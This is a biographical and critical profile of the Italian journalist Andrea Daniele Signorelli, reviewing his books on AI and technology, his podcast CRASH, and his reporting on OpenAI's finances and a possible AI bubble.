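# Andrea Daniele Signorelli: Italian technology journalist and author

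## Entry into journalism and a first book on AI, to 2019

Andrea Daniele Signorelli, born in 1982, is an Italian freelance journalist who writes about new technologies and their relationship with politics and society. He is the author of several books, including *Technosapiens* (2021) and *Simulacri digitali* (2025), and of the podcast *CRASH*.

Signorelli writes for newspapers and magazines. His contributor page at the Italian architecture and design magazine Domus, *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, lists La Stampa, a national daily based in Turin; the Italian edition of Wired; Domani, another national daily; and Il Tascabile, the online cultural magazine of the Treccani encyclopedia institute. His speaker page at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, also titled *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, lists the Rome daily la Repubblica instead of La Stampa. Both lists end with "and others",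 so the difference probably means little. The lists describe his recent career, since Domani only began publishing in 2020. The public profiles omit his education, his first jobs and his 2017 book on artificial intelligence (AI).

### The book and its range

*Rivoluzione Artificiale* (Signorelli, 2019), subtitled "Man in the age of intelligent machines", introduced AI to readers with no technical training. Informant published the first edition in June 2017, and the Milan publisher Ledizioni issued the second in April 2019. By then, Informant was also the name of a Ledizioni series of long-form journalism.

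The opening chapter seems to be the original 2017 text, since Signorelli writes that "almost sixty years" have passed since a 1958 newspaper article, which fits 2017 better than 2019. That would make its predictions about two years older than the paperback, which matters when judging their accuracy.

The book has four chapters. The first covers how machines learn and whether AI will reach superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in every intellectual task. The second is on ethics, with sections on whether robots could have a right to life and procreation, freedom from slavery, speech and the vote. The third is on dangers, starting with existential risk, a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and then covering algorithmic prejudice, policing by algorithm, autonomous weapons and "the collapse of reality". The last is on work, and covers mass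 unemployment, universal income and two "new utopias", accelerationism and fully automated luxury communism. The book gives robot ethics 28 pages and the dangers 18, a proportion few authors would choose today.

Superintelligence and existential risk are usually discussed together because people may have no way of stopping or correcting a machine that outthinks them at everything and pursues a goal they did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made this argument widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his opening pages, Signorelli asks whether programs that do one task could develop into rivals to humans in every respect. He leaves the question open but does not dismiss the worry as science fiction, because serious scientists are studying it. Their interest is a good reason to look into the matter, but it is little evidence of how likely the outcome is.

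### Can machines think?

Signorelli opens the book with a question the British mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950, whether machines can think. He answers that they still cannot, but that people can feed a machine so much data that it finds connections in it. His first example is the Facebook feature that suggested names for the faces in a group photograph. The software predicted who was in a new picture from the pictures the user had posted over the years and the profiles of the user's friends. Gmail's spam filter and Amazon's book recommendations depend on the same ability to sort and associate data.

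He then argues that this has little to do with understanding. A program can learn to find cats in photographs without knowing what a cat is. He writes that the computer that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 had no idea what it was doing.

All of this depends on a distinction between doing a task and understanding it, which Signorelli treats as obvious but Turing did not. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test of whether a questioner who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine can tell which is which. On that approach, anyone who objects that the machine merely relates data to other data would also have to explain what people do that is so different.

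In 2017 an easy reply to Turing was that a Go program could do nothing except play Go. That reply is much weaker now that language models can explain what a cat is, write software and prove theorems. Anyone who still denies that these models think needs an argument that does not depend on their skills being narrow.

Signorelli is less categorical a few pages later. He describes software that is coming closer to human kinds of reasoning, and asks what we would owe to a machine that behaved as if it were conscious, and whether we would first have to establish that its consciousness was real. He also notes that people build such machines to work for them, and that giving the machines basic rights might defeat that purpose. The flat "no" on the first page is therefore best read as a judgment about the machines of 2017 that leaves open what later ones could be.

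Signorelli made a fairly good forecast about chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by answering questions with more questions, in 1966. Signorelli argued that this old idea would be the next big thing because of computing power and the quantity of data that people now produce online. The text assistants of 2017 still needed human operators for difficult cases, and none could organize a whole holiday. He thought it only a matter of time before bots answered in a simple, conversational and coherent way, and they now do. He was less accurate about how they would learn to do this. He expected them to absorb users' social profiles, apps and web behavior, but today's chatbots owe their fluency mainly to training on enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people other than the user.

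### Rules, data and the Perceptron

Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Deep learning is a type of machine learning that passes data through many layers of processing, each more abstract than the last. Signorelli explains both through a dispute that divided AI researchers in the 1950s.

On one side were the researchers who wanted to instruct the machine from above. To translate Italian into English, they would give a computer the grammar and vocabulary of both languages and have it convert one sentence into the other. The usual name for this is symbolic AI, and Signorelli also calls it "creationist". The other side, his "evolutionists", were a small minority who wanted the machine to work out the patterns for itself from examples, by trial and error. (The label is a metaphor. It does not refer to programs that imitate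 natural selection.)

Signorelli counts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, among the real successes of the symbolic approach. He says the approach stalled because it demands a huge amount of human labor and works only where the rules are clear, as in mathematics or chess. Its results were nowhere near acceptable in translation, which is full of exceptions and depends on context. He says so many able people backed the symbolic approach because chess and mathematics take a lot of intelligence in humans, so success at them looked like a sign that the rest would follow. That inference was wrong because the tasks that are hard for machines turned out to be quite different from those that are hard for people.

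His main character is Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell University psychologist who sided with the minority and designed the Perceptron, a machine that imitated neurons. It had 400 light detectors wired to motors and knobs. Rosenblatt trained it by supervised learning, which means showing the machine an example, comparing its answer with the right one and adjusting the machine accordingly.

The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand. In the form that textbooks now teach, a perceptron multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, its answer y is 1, and otherwise y is 0. The trainer then supplies the correct answer t, and each weight changes as follows:

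new w = old w + (t − y) × x

Suppose the machine has two light sensors, left and right. Both weights start at 0, the threshold is 0, and the machine should answer 1 only when the mark is on the right. A mark on the left gives a total of 0 and the answer 0, which is correct, so the weights stay the same. A mark on the right also gives 0, which is wrong. Here t − y equals 1, so the right sensor's weight rises to 1. After that, the machine gets both cases right. In Rosenblatt's hardware, knobs stored the weights and motors turned the knobs.

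Signorelli summarizes the principle by saying that success strengthens the links between neurons and failure weakens them. This is accurate enough for a general reader, though under the rule above the machine learns only from its mistakes.

Signorelli tells this story mainly because of what people promised. In 1958 the New York Times announced an electronic brain that would be able to recognize its surroundings without human training within a year, and would one day become conscious of itself and perhaps explore other planets. The demonstration showed only that the machine could tell left from right. Signorelli suggests that Rosenblatt exaggerated to secure money from the US Navy, and that he probably knew how absurd the expectations were. The evidence that he knew is thin. Signorelli quotes a 1962 preface in which Rosenblatt complains that popularizers insist on writing "perceptron" with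 a capital P, as if it were one piece of hardware and not a class of theoretical networks. Rosenblatt was clearly tired of his publicists, but the complaint doesn't show whether he had stopped believing in the promises.

Signorelli also gets some of the history wrong. He credits Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described a network of artificial neurons in 1943, with a system that could learn from experience. Their paper showed that such a network could compute logical functions, but it gave no procedure for learning from examples. The five-ton machine of 1958 was an IBM 704, an ordinary computer of the time that ran Rosenblatt's method as a program. The Perceptron with the 400 light detectors came later, and the "eight neurons" Signorelli attributes to it were only its output units.

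These slips do not damage his point that the publicity greatly exaggerated what the machine could do. But the Perceptron is an odd cautionary tale, as Signorelli partly acknowledges when he notes that modern neural networks work on the same basic principle and that the old promises have partly come true. Rosenblatt's admirers were right about the method, though they expected results more than half a century too early. A reader who learned from the episode only that AI enthusiasts exaggerate would have been badly prepared for the years after 2017.

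Signorelli was less wary of the publicity about AI in his own day. In the same chapter, he cites IBM's Watson as software that helps doctors spot the first signs of skin cancer with extreme precision. Watson proved disappointing in medicine, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

### Driverless cars

In 2017, Signorelli wrote that the first commercial self-driving cars might begin to circulate in cities in 2022. The forecast was good, though its date was slightly late. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. A competitor, Cruise, started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Waymo later extended its service to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

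His worry about these cars has held up less well than the date. When something unexpected happens, software has to choose between swerving, which risks hitting pedestrians, and going straight on, which risks injuring the passenger. He asks whether we want to sit in a vehicle that under some conditions would in effect be programmed to kill us. This is a real philosophical dilemma, but it concerns a very small share of driving. A passenger would first want to know how often the car crashes. Waymo's own published analyses find fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for human drivers.

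In a notorious accident in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The car had failed to detect that someone was underneath it, which was a failure of competence more than an ethical choice about whom to sacrifice.

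### Automation and the end of work

The suspension is also relevant to the boldest claim in the opening chapter. Signorelli argues that robots and software can do a very wide range of jobs, sometimes more precisely than people and at much lower cost. He says the threat now extends beyond unskilled labor, since programs already help lawyers search for similar cases and doctors look for tumors. This raises the specter of mass unemployment, and stopping or even slowing the "robotic revolution" is, in his words, a vain hope.

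He asserts that last step more than he argues for it. A technology that many countries and companies want is hard to stop, but it can be slowed. A state regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads in a day, and licensing rules, liability law and unions can all delay a machine that works well. Delay matters a good deal to the people concerned, because a profession can shrink through retirement over thirty years but not over three.

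The argument also has an earlier gap, because software that takes over a task does not always take over the job. A lawyer who finds precedents faster may handle more clients, or charge less and attract new ones. Ledizioni took this more relaxed line in its publicity for Simbula's *Professione robot 2.0* (2018), another book in the Informant series, writing that the advance of the robots is under way and will sweep aside those who ignore it, but that people have always found ways to adapt. Signorelli thinks individual adaptation is not enough and wants society itself to change.

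Nine years after the first edition, AI has not caused mass unemployment, though there are signs of harm to workers starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to employment of more experienced workers. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused, since interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring at about the same time.

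Signorelli gave no date for mass unemployment, so the record to date cannot refute him. It fits his claim that educated workers would also be exposed, but gives little support to his urgency.

His answer to the threat is a post-work society, in which paid work no longer dominates people's lives. He writes cautiously that people need not resign themselves to becoming superfluous, but should "probably" start to imagine such a society, which measures like a universal income might make possible. He mentions fully automated luxury communism, the idea that machines could produce enough for everyone to live well with little or no labor, only as an example of the more extreme proposals. Marrone (2020), in *Comunismo robotico*, starts from the motive that might lead there. Companies raise profits by cutting the cost of labor, and the deepest cut is to eliminate the job. He then asks whether this is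 capitalism's last stage.

Accelerationism, the other utopia in Signorelli's last chapter, is a family of theories holding that technological and capitalist change should be, or inevitably will be, sped up. Accelerationists disagree about almost everything else. The British philosopher Nick Land imagined capital as a process that builds a planetary intelligence and may eventually discard human beings. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams answered him from the left in a manifesto, published in Italian by EuroNomade (2013). They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they argue, but only within fixed limits. They want an acceleration that also has direction, through an experimental search of possibilities that capitalism shuts out. García Farjat, in *Notas sobre la posibilidad de una sociedad postrabajo en el proyecto aceleracionista*, presents their post-work project,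 with its strengths and failings, as an alternative to a culture that glorifies work as the only valid way to live and fulfill oneself.

Srnicek and Williams thus arrive at the idea of a post-work society differently from Signorelli in his opening pages. They want automation because it could free people from jobs, and they would want it just as much if unemployment were low. Signorelli starts from automation that nobody can stop and concludes that society will have to adjust. The mixed evidence on employment is therefore a bigger problem for him than for them. If most people keep their jobs, he loses his main reason for calling the question urgent, while the case that people would be better off working less doesn't depend on how many jobs are lost.

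## Technosapiens and the podcast CRASH, 2020 to 2024

D Editore published Signorelli's next book, *Technosapiens*, in 2021, with the subtitle "How the human being turns into a machine". Its argument does not depend on how many jobs machines take.

*Technosapiens* reverses the familiar worry that AI is becoming more human, according to the publisher's description on the book's Barnes & Noble page. In this account, the greater change is in human beings, who are becoming more like machines. Digital technologies are merging with the body, from today's smartphones through the augmented-reality headsets of the near future to the "utopias" of brain-computer interfaces, and are creating the conditions for a more efficient, rational, fast and measurable humanity. The description also raises the questions of who really gains from this and what people will lose. It gives no evidence for its claims,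 so the thesis can be judged from it only in outline.

In *Rivoluzione Artificiale*, Signorelli had asked what would become of workers once robots and software could do their jobs at lower cost. His worry there was that people would no longer be needed, while in *Technosapiens* it is what they will turn into. The two problems can be connected, because a job is easier to automate once a company has broken it into steps and timed each one. But they call for different remedies. A universal income would help a warehouse worker whom a robot has replaced, but it would do much less for one who still has to keep up with a scanner, beyond making it easier to quit.

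People can become like machines physically, when a device joins the body, or in their conduct, when they start to act in ways that suit a device. The thesis conflates the two, but either can happen without the other. Someone with a pacemaker is no more efficient or measurable in character than before, and the warehouse worker has no implant. The philosopher Andy Clark had also argued, in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), that people have always extended themselves with tools and that this is typical of human beings. If he is right, merging with technology is nothing to fear in itself, and Signorelli's case has to depend on the change in conduct and on who profits from it.

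Brain-computer interfaces show why the distinction matters. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024. Its early patients had paralysis and used the implant to control a computer. This is about as literal a fusion of body and machine as anyone has achieved, and it restored abilities the patients had lost. A phone that counts its owner's steps and ranks her against her friends is a better example of what the blurb warns about, even though it isn't implanted in her body.

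### The podcast

In *CRASH – La chiave per il digitale* ("The key to the digital world"), Signorelli set out to help listeners find their way in a digital world that he calls chaotic and often indecipherable. Each week he explains one subject, such as deep learning, virtual reality, cryptocurrencies or surveillance capitalism (the business of collecting data about people to predict and influence what they do). He makes the show with VOIS, an Italian podcast company. UPA's *Francesco Tassi*, a short biography of VOIS's founder, credits the company with over 22% of the Italian podcast audience, a figure that probably comes from VOIS itself.

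Episodes come out on Wednesdays and mostly last 14 to 20 minutes. The show was running by 16 November 2022. It had probably started not long before, since Signorelli released episode 100 on 13 November 2024 and a weekly podcast could have released 105 episodes between those dates. By 1 January 2025 the feed held 114 entries, including repeats titled "RE-CRASH".

The episode of 16 November 2022 is close in theme to *Technosapiens*. Signorelli says that work, free time and exercise are turning into one big video game, in which apps and devices hand out prizes, digital medals and punishments and push people to give their best at all times. He asks why this is happening and who really gains. The answer surely varies. A runner who buys a watch to beat her own times has chosen the game and can stop playing, but a delivery rider whose app gives the best shifts to the highest scorers has not chosen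 it, and the company gains most. "Gamification", the usual word, covers both cases, though only the second gives much reason to complain.

### The metaverse, web3 and digital property

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta and promised a metaverse, a network of virtual worlds in which people would meet, work and shop as avatars. Signorelli thought Zuckerberg had picked the wrong technology. In the episode of 14 December 2022 he argues that virtual reality cuts people off from their surroundings, while augmented reality adds digital elements to the physical world, requires no avatar and is much more practical in daily life. The title says that the future is in augmented reality, but in the description he writes only that the digital future "could" be very different from the one Zuckerberg imagined. Signorelli was also a guest on *Cronache dal Metaverso* ("Chronicles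 from the Metaverse") on 26 April 2023.

Signorelli was right about the metaverse and partly right about what would replace it. Meta has since shifted towards smart glasses, and the Ray-Ban models it makes with EssilorLuxottica have sold in the millions. These glasses leave the wearer in the physical world, as Signorelli expected, but most have only a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, with no display to overlay digital content on what the wearer sees.

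This is in some tension with *Technosapiens*, which treats augmented-reality headsets as a stage on the way to the human machine. In the podcast they are the less alienating choice. Both can be true, but the advantage he sees in the technology also makes the older worry worse. Glasses practical enough to wear all day can collect data the whole time, whereas people take off a virtual-reality headset after an hour.

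Web3 is a proposed version of the internet that runs on blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers so that no single company controls them. Its supporters said it would take economic power from Silicon Valley's giants and distribute it to users, who would own tokens, or digital shares, in the services they used. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Signorelli asked in an episode title whether web3 might be a scam. In the description, he instead writes that web3 risks being yet another step towards the financialization of every aspect of life online, and that the usual people will benefit.

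Financialization can happen in the open, without the deception a scam requires. If a social network pays users for their posts in tradable tokens that also carry votes, users start to behave like investors. Anyone with enough money can buy votes, and the founders and their backers often hold large blocks of tokens before the public joins. A few people can therefore end up controlling a service that has no central owner, even if everyone involved has been honest.

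That is a good reason to doubt the promise of equality. The larger fear was that web3 would put a price on everything people do online. That has not happened, mainly because most people never used web3.

Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) were web3's best-known product. An NFT is a blockchain entry that identifies one particular item, often a digital picture, and records who holds the token. In the episode of 28 December 2022, Signorelli reports that the market for digital art and collectibles with NFTs had fallen by almost 90%. He says that the speculative bubble had burst and that many purchases, some for millions of dollars, had turned out to be absurd. He writes that the death of NFTs seems undeniable, then asks whether it really is. The question was fair, since a crash in prices does not show that a technology is useless. But the market has not returned to its earlier peak, and nobody has found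 a use for NFTs that attracts ordinary buyers nearly as much as the profits once did.

The title of Signorelli's episode of 23 November 2022, "On the side of piracy", suggests that he sympathizes with people who copy files. In the description, he asks whether downloading a pirated film is really like stealing, and whether free sharing, which he acknowledges is illegal, could be above all an extraordinary way to give everyone equal access to culture. He also asks whether Spotify and Netflix would exist without the innovations that pirates introduced.

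The last question has a better answer for Spotify than for Netflix. Spotify's founders wanted to offer something more convenient than illegal downloads. Netflix began renting DVDs by mail in 1998, a year before the file-sharing service Napster appeared, but it later moved into streaming, a market that pirates had helped to create. The equal-access argument is strongest for works that nobody sells any more. Someone still has to pay the people who make a new film, and the description does not address that.

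In an episode of CRASH on 7 December 2022, Signorelli argued that a growing part of the web was vanishing and compared it to a digital Library of Alexandria that perhaps cannot burn down but is certainly losing pieces. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) supported his claim, finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. He repeated the episode on 1 January 2025.

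### Who is the author of an AI picture?

In the description of the 21 December 2022 episode, Signorelli mentions DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that exaggerated the patterns a neural network detected in a photograph, and Midjourney, which makes pictures from written instructions. He asks, without offering a thesis, whether algorithms can be artists, whether AI can be creative, and who is the true author of a work that a deep learning system designed.

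The question was topical because that August Jason Allen had won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made in Midjourney. He said he had revised his instructions at least 624 times. The author could be Allen, the company that built Midjourney, the artists whose pictures trained it, the program itself, or nobody. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts the program had generated. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruling on another AI picture confirmed that American copyright law requires a human author.

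These decisions settle who can own the rights in the United States, but not whether a machine can be creative. In 2017 Signorelli remarked that the computer playing Go had no idea what it was doing, which would seem to rule it out as an artist if artists have to know what they are doing. By 2022 he was at least prepared to ask whether a machine could be creative.

### Predictive algorithms and free will

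In episode 100, released on 13 November 2024, Signorelli discusses free will and predictive algorithms, which use past data to estimate what a person will do or want and often act on the estimate. He sets aside the question of whether people are really free to choose their actions, which he says will go on forever. But he asserts "with a certain confidence" that as we delegate more and more responsibility to these algorithms, we are giving up our ability to determine the future and so, from a certain point of view, our free will.

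The last step follows only if free will is at least partly the ability to shape what happens next, a premise he leaves out. A prisoner has very little say over his future, but few people would conclude that he has lost his free will. Signorelli may have had this in mind when he added "from a certain point of view". His argument is about control, and it is more convincing without the claim about free will.

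Even so, delegation can be a free choice. A driver who lets an app pick the route has decided that she cares about arriving on time and not about which streets she takes, and she can ignore the app at any corner. She gives up a small decision to gain control over something that matters more to her, as people do when they hire an accountant.

This reply is good as long as she can take the decision back and knows roughly what she has handed over, but sometimes she doesn't. Suppose a listener chooses jazz 60% of the time and folk 40%, and a music app always plays whatever she is most likely to want, so it plays only jazz. In the next month's data, she hears nothing else, and the prediction looks even better than before, partly because the app acted on it. Real recommendation systems deliberately try out unfamiliar material, so how far they narrow anyone's taste has to be measured. Signorelli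 goes too far in treating the loss of control as certain.

The reply fails completely when the person affected has delegated nothing. When a bank lets software decide on loans, the applicant lives with the result of the bank's choice. She had no control over a human loan officer's decision either, but she could try another bank, where someone else would look at her case. If both banks buy the same software, she gets the same answer from both. Each bank may have decided freely and sensibly, but together they have produced a system that nobody chose and that judges people by past patterns. Signorelli's "we" makes most sense when it refers to a whole society in this position.

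### Nick Land's techno-apocalypse

On 25 December 2024 Signorelli repeated an episode called "Techno-apocalypse: the philosophy of Nick Land". He describes Land as the father of accelerationism and as hallucinatory, cryptic and often incomprehensible. According to Signorelli, the theory promotes, "or rather, predicts", an uncontrolled fusion of technology and human beings, the ruin of the world, and the triumph of both AI and the most extreme capitalism. He asserts that Land prophesied almost thirty years ago what is happening now. He ends by asking what countermeasures could stop these visions from becoming completely real.

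The claim about prophecy is too generous. AI and the companies that build it have advanced enormously, but the world is not in ruins, and people have not fused with their machines in any sense that would have surprised a reader in the 1990s. Signorelli describes Land as cryptic, and it is also easy to find seemingly correct predictions in cryptic writing. A fair test would have to establish what Land thought would not happen, and by when.

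Signorelli's correction of "promotes" to "predicts" is more useful because it lets him take Land seriously as a forecaster without wanting what Land describes. In his closing question, he goes further and assumes that people can still change the outcome. In 2017 he had called stopping or even slowing the robotic revolution a vain hope, and had listed accelerationism among the "new utopias". The difference is probably due in part to a change of subject, since the word "utopia" fits the left-wing accelerationists who want to free people from work much better than it fits Land. But Signorelli now asks for countermeasures, so he no longer thinks that society can only adapt.

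## Reporting on the AI boom and Simulacri digitali, 2024 to 2026

While he was making CRASH, Signorelli also wrote for Guerre di Rete ("Network Wars"), an Italian publication on technology and power. The journalist Carola Frediani started it as a weekly newsletter in 2018 and added a website in March 2022. Its subjects include cybersecurity, surveillance, online censorship and AI. Volunteers run it on a nonprofit basis, with some funding from readers. It launched its third crowdfunding campaign in September 2025, and the following month Frediani (2025) wrote in *Il mistero dei droni sugli aeroporti* that the newsletter had 15,000 subscribers. The newsletter has never accepted sponsors or advertising, so Signorelli does not risk offending advertisers there, though readers who donate may prefer negative coverage of big technology companies.

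In 2024 Frediani and Signorelli started Digital Conflicts, a free, twice-monthly newsletter in English. *Trump tech policy* (Frediani, 2024) described it as mainly an adaptation of her Italian newsletter, expanded and changed for foreign readers, with particular attention to Europe. In January 2025, for example, *Italia, Musk e Ue* (Frediani, 2025) examined a possible €1.5 billion contract for Elon Musk's SpaceX to provide secure satellite communications to the Italian government and armed forces. Digital Conflicts ran an issue on "Starlink, Italy and the EU". Its next three issues covered Paragon, an Israeli company whose customers had used its spyware against journalists and activists in Italy.

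The English newsletter seems to have stopped there. Reletter's *DIGITAL CONFLICTS*, a directory entry from spring 2026, lists 24 issues and shows that the last came out about a year earlier. That issue, "Why the Paragon Case Won't Go Away", has nearly the same title as Frediani's *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente* (2025), the Italian issue of 16 June. But Guerre di Rete's *Il riepilogo del mese* (2025) for September still listed an English newsletter among the projects the crowdfunding would support, so the editors may have hoped to resume it.

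### OpenAI's need for money

Signorelli wrote about the finances of the AI companies on the Italian site. Frediani presented his article "Tutti i guai di OpenAI" ("All of OpenAI's troubles") to her readers on 12 January 2025. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the previous October, at a valuation of $157 billion, from investors including Thrive Capital, Nvidia, Microsoft and SoftBank. Signorelli asks why the startup needed so much money, and observes that the media usually celebrate such rounds as a sign of enormous potential instead.

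It was a good question, because a funding round also shows how much cash a company is using up. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Signorelli's article describes a company whose prospects nobody questioned, despite its exorbitant costs, internal divisions and possibly imminent technical barriers. OpenAI even asked its investors not to fund five rivals: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. The request suggests that OpenAI had a strong position with investors but may have been unsure of its lead.

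He was right about the costs, but the technical barriers mattered much less than he feared. In late 2024 several news outlets reported that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains than before. OpenAI and its competitors improved their models further by training them to reason at length before answering, and progress has since sped up.

### The AI bubble

In October 2025 Signorelli published "La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale sta per scoppiare" ("The AI bubble is about to burst"). To call AI a bubble is to claim that investment in it far exceeds the earnings it can produce, so valuations will collapse. The newsletter's October summary, also titled *Il riepilogo del mese* (Guerre di Rete, 2025), used his title as its headline, with a question mark added.

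His argument begins with the investment in AI, which he puts in the trillions. He writes that the money spent on training and running large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has so far produced no economic results worth noting. A young industry can survive that if it can earn the money back later, but Signorelli says it is not at all clear what a sustainable business model would be. Startups are burning cash, and some of the financing is opaque. He concludes that the hype about AI, "not only financial", could prove a colossal disappointment.

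Nvidia's deal with OpenAI shows why the financing worried people. In September 2025 the chipmaker announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centers with Nvidia's chips. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup and the startup spends it all on the chipmaker's hardware, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the startup reports a large investment from a respected partner, but no outside customer has paid either of them. The chips are real and the deal may be legal, but the sales are poor evidence of demand for the startup's products. If the startup fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

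A year later, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion.

The revenue is strong evidence against the claim that language models produce no economic results worth noting. Signorelli had written "for the moment", which allowed for change, but a reader of his article would not have expected this much within a year.

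The loss supports what he says about burning cash. OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion to take in $10 billion, and adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees. In 2024 it expected to lose about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, and by the third quarter of 2026 the loss was about $1.09. The two figures may be defined differently, but if they are roughly comparable, that is a modest improvement for a company whose sales had grown about tenfold.

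Neither number shows whether the business model is sustainable. If OpenAI loses money on each customer, more customers will increase its losses. If it earns money on each customer and spends it all on developing the next model, it could in principle stop developing and become profitable. But a company that stops will soon be selling an outdated model, unless its competitors stop too. Some of the development spending is therefore closer to a running cost than an investment, and OpenAI can't simply leave it out to show that the business is healthy.

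His point about repayment still holds despite the growth in revenue. If companies spend $1 trillion on data centers that last five years, they must clear $200 billion a year after running costs to get the money back. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue is $40 billion a year, and it is clearing nothing. Other companies also sell AI, and several can pay for their data centers out of large profits from older businesses, so this doesn't prove that ruin is coming. But the industry needs years of continued growth. Fortune (December 2026), in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", relayed a report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

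The prediction in Signorelli's title has held up worst, since the collapse has not come fourteen months after he published it. In the month of publication, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, more than three times the figure in his January article.

The left-wing news site Contropiano was still confident in August 2026, when it published Giacché and Tonoletti's *IA* (2026), an essay whose full title means "AI: the bubble and the pin". In their introduction, the site's editors recalled an analysis of AI finance that they had shared with Guerre di Rete almost a year earlier, quite possibly Signorelli's. They wrote that recent developments seemed to confirm their suspicion that the bubble was in a far more than critical condition. That may be true, but "about to burst" is useful to readers mainly because it indicates when, and a warning that stands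 for about a year no longer does that.

Signorelli also ties the financial question too closely to the technical one. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but people kept buying books from the company. AI investors could likewise lose a fortune even if the technology does most of what its makers promised. Language models have not been a colossal disappointment as technology. By late 2026, they could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day and had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

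### Simulacri digitali

In *Simulacri digitali*, Signorelli extends his suspicion of the stories behind share prices to daily life. ADD Editore published the 248-page book in 2025 with the subtitle "The hallucinations and deceptions of new technologies". According to the publisher's description (Signorelli, 2025), the way people narrate technology perhaps does more than technology itself to shape the present and steer the future. The publisher calls this story rigged and says that marketing, storytelling and finance create the illusion of a future, which helps to transform reality for political, economic and speculative ends.

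The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a story can change the world in this way. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. AI companies benefit from the reverse. Investors hear that AI will transform the economy, so they pay for data centers, which allow the companies to train better models, and the original story becomes more believable. Daniela Fontana, who reviewed the book in Megliounlibro's *Abitare il futuro tra IA, social e Media Education* (2026), sums up its position similarly, writing that expectations that arise in the media are no longer mere projections but facts that shape everyday life.

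The title comes from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used "simulacrum" for a representation that no longer refers to an original and is taken for reality. He described four stages leading to it, which holiday photographs on social media can illustrate. In the first, a woman posts an unedited picture of herself on a beach. In the second, she edits the picture to make the beach look better. In the third, she poses in a studio, and the picture hides that there was no holiday. In the fourth, the woman doesn't exist either. The book covers virtual influencers, which fit Baudrillard's definition better than almost anything else on the internet. One of them, Lil Miquela, is a computer-generated character who appeared on Instagram in 2016 and has millions of followers, many of whom know she isn't real.

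They fit it better than the AI industry does. If the story about technology is rigged, it must distort some truth, which puts it at Baudrillard's second stage. Signorelli's article on the bubble depends on there being such a truth, because he compares what AI companies promise with what they earn, and the comparison would be pointless if nothing real lay behind the promises. A strict reader of Baudrillard would say the original has disappeared, but Signorelli needs it as a reporter. This is to his credit, though it makes "simulacrum" a somewhat grander word than his argument requires.

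The claim that the story matters more than the technology is also hard to reconcile with the failure of the metaverse, which Signorelli had foreseen in CRASH. Mark Zuckerberg had a story and tens of billions of dollars to spend, but people still did not want to hold meetings as avatars. OpenAI released ChatGPT with very little marketing, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Money and publicity can speed up a technology by years or keep a bad one going for a while, but they couldn't make people want the metaverse, and newspaper coverage in 1958 couldn't make the Perceptron conscious.

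The book also covers longtermism and transhumanism, two movements with very ambitious visions of the future. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for it partly by calculating that some 80 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and its population stays about the same size. Cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would then save 8 billion lives in expectation, about as many as are alive today. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as disease, aging and perhaps death.

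Fontana names both movements among the book's subjects but does not report Signorelli's verdict on either. The publisher's phrase "illusions of immortality" suggests that Signorelli does not expect the transhumanists to live forever. Both movements could serve the interests he describes, since a founder would find it easier to raise money if he could tell investors that his product will decide the fate of trillions of people. But a belief can be true even if companies profit from it, as smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire. A critic of longtermism still has to answer its argument, for instance by saying that no one can tell what would help people a million years from now, or that merely possible people do not have the same claim on us as living ones.

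Companion robots are a less clear case of deception than the subtitle might suggest. Paro, a Japanese robot in the form of a baby seal, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it, and care homes use it for people with dementia. A resident who feels calmer with it really is calmer, even though its affection is simulated. Whether Paro is good for her depends largely on how the care home uses the time it saves. If her family and the staff visit less because she has the seal, she loses company and may no longer be able to complain about it.

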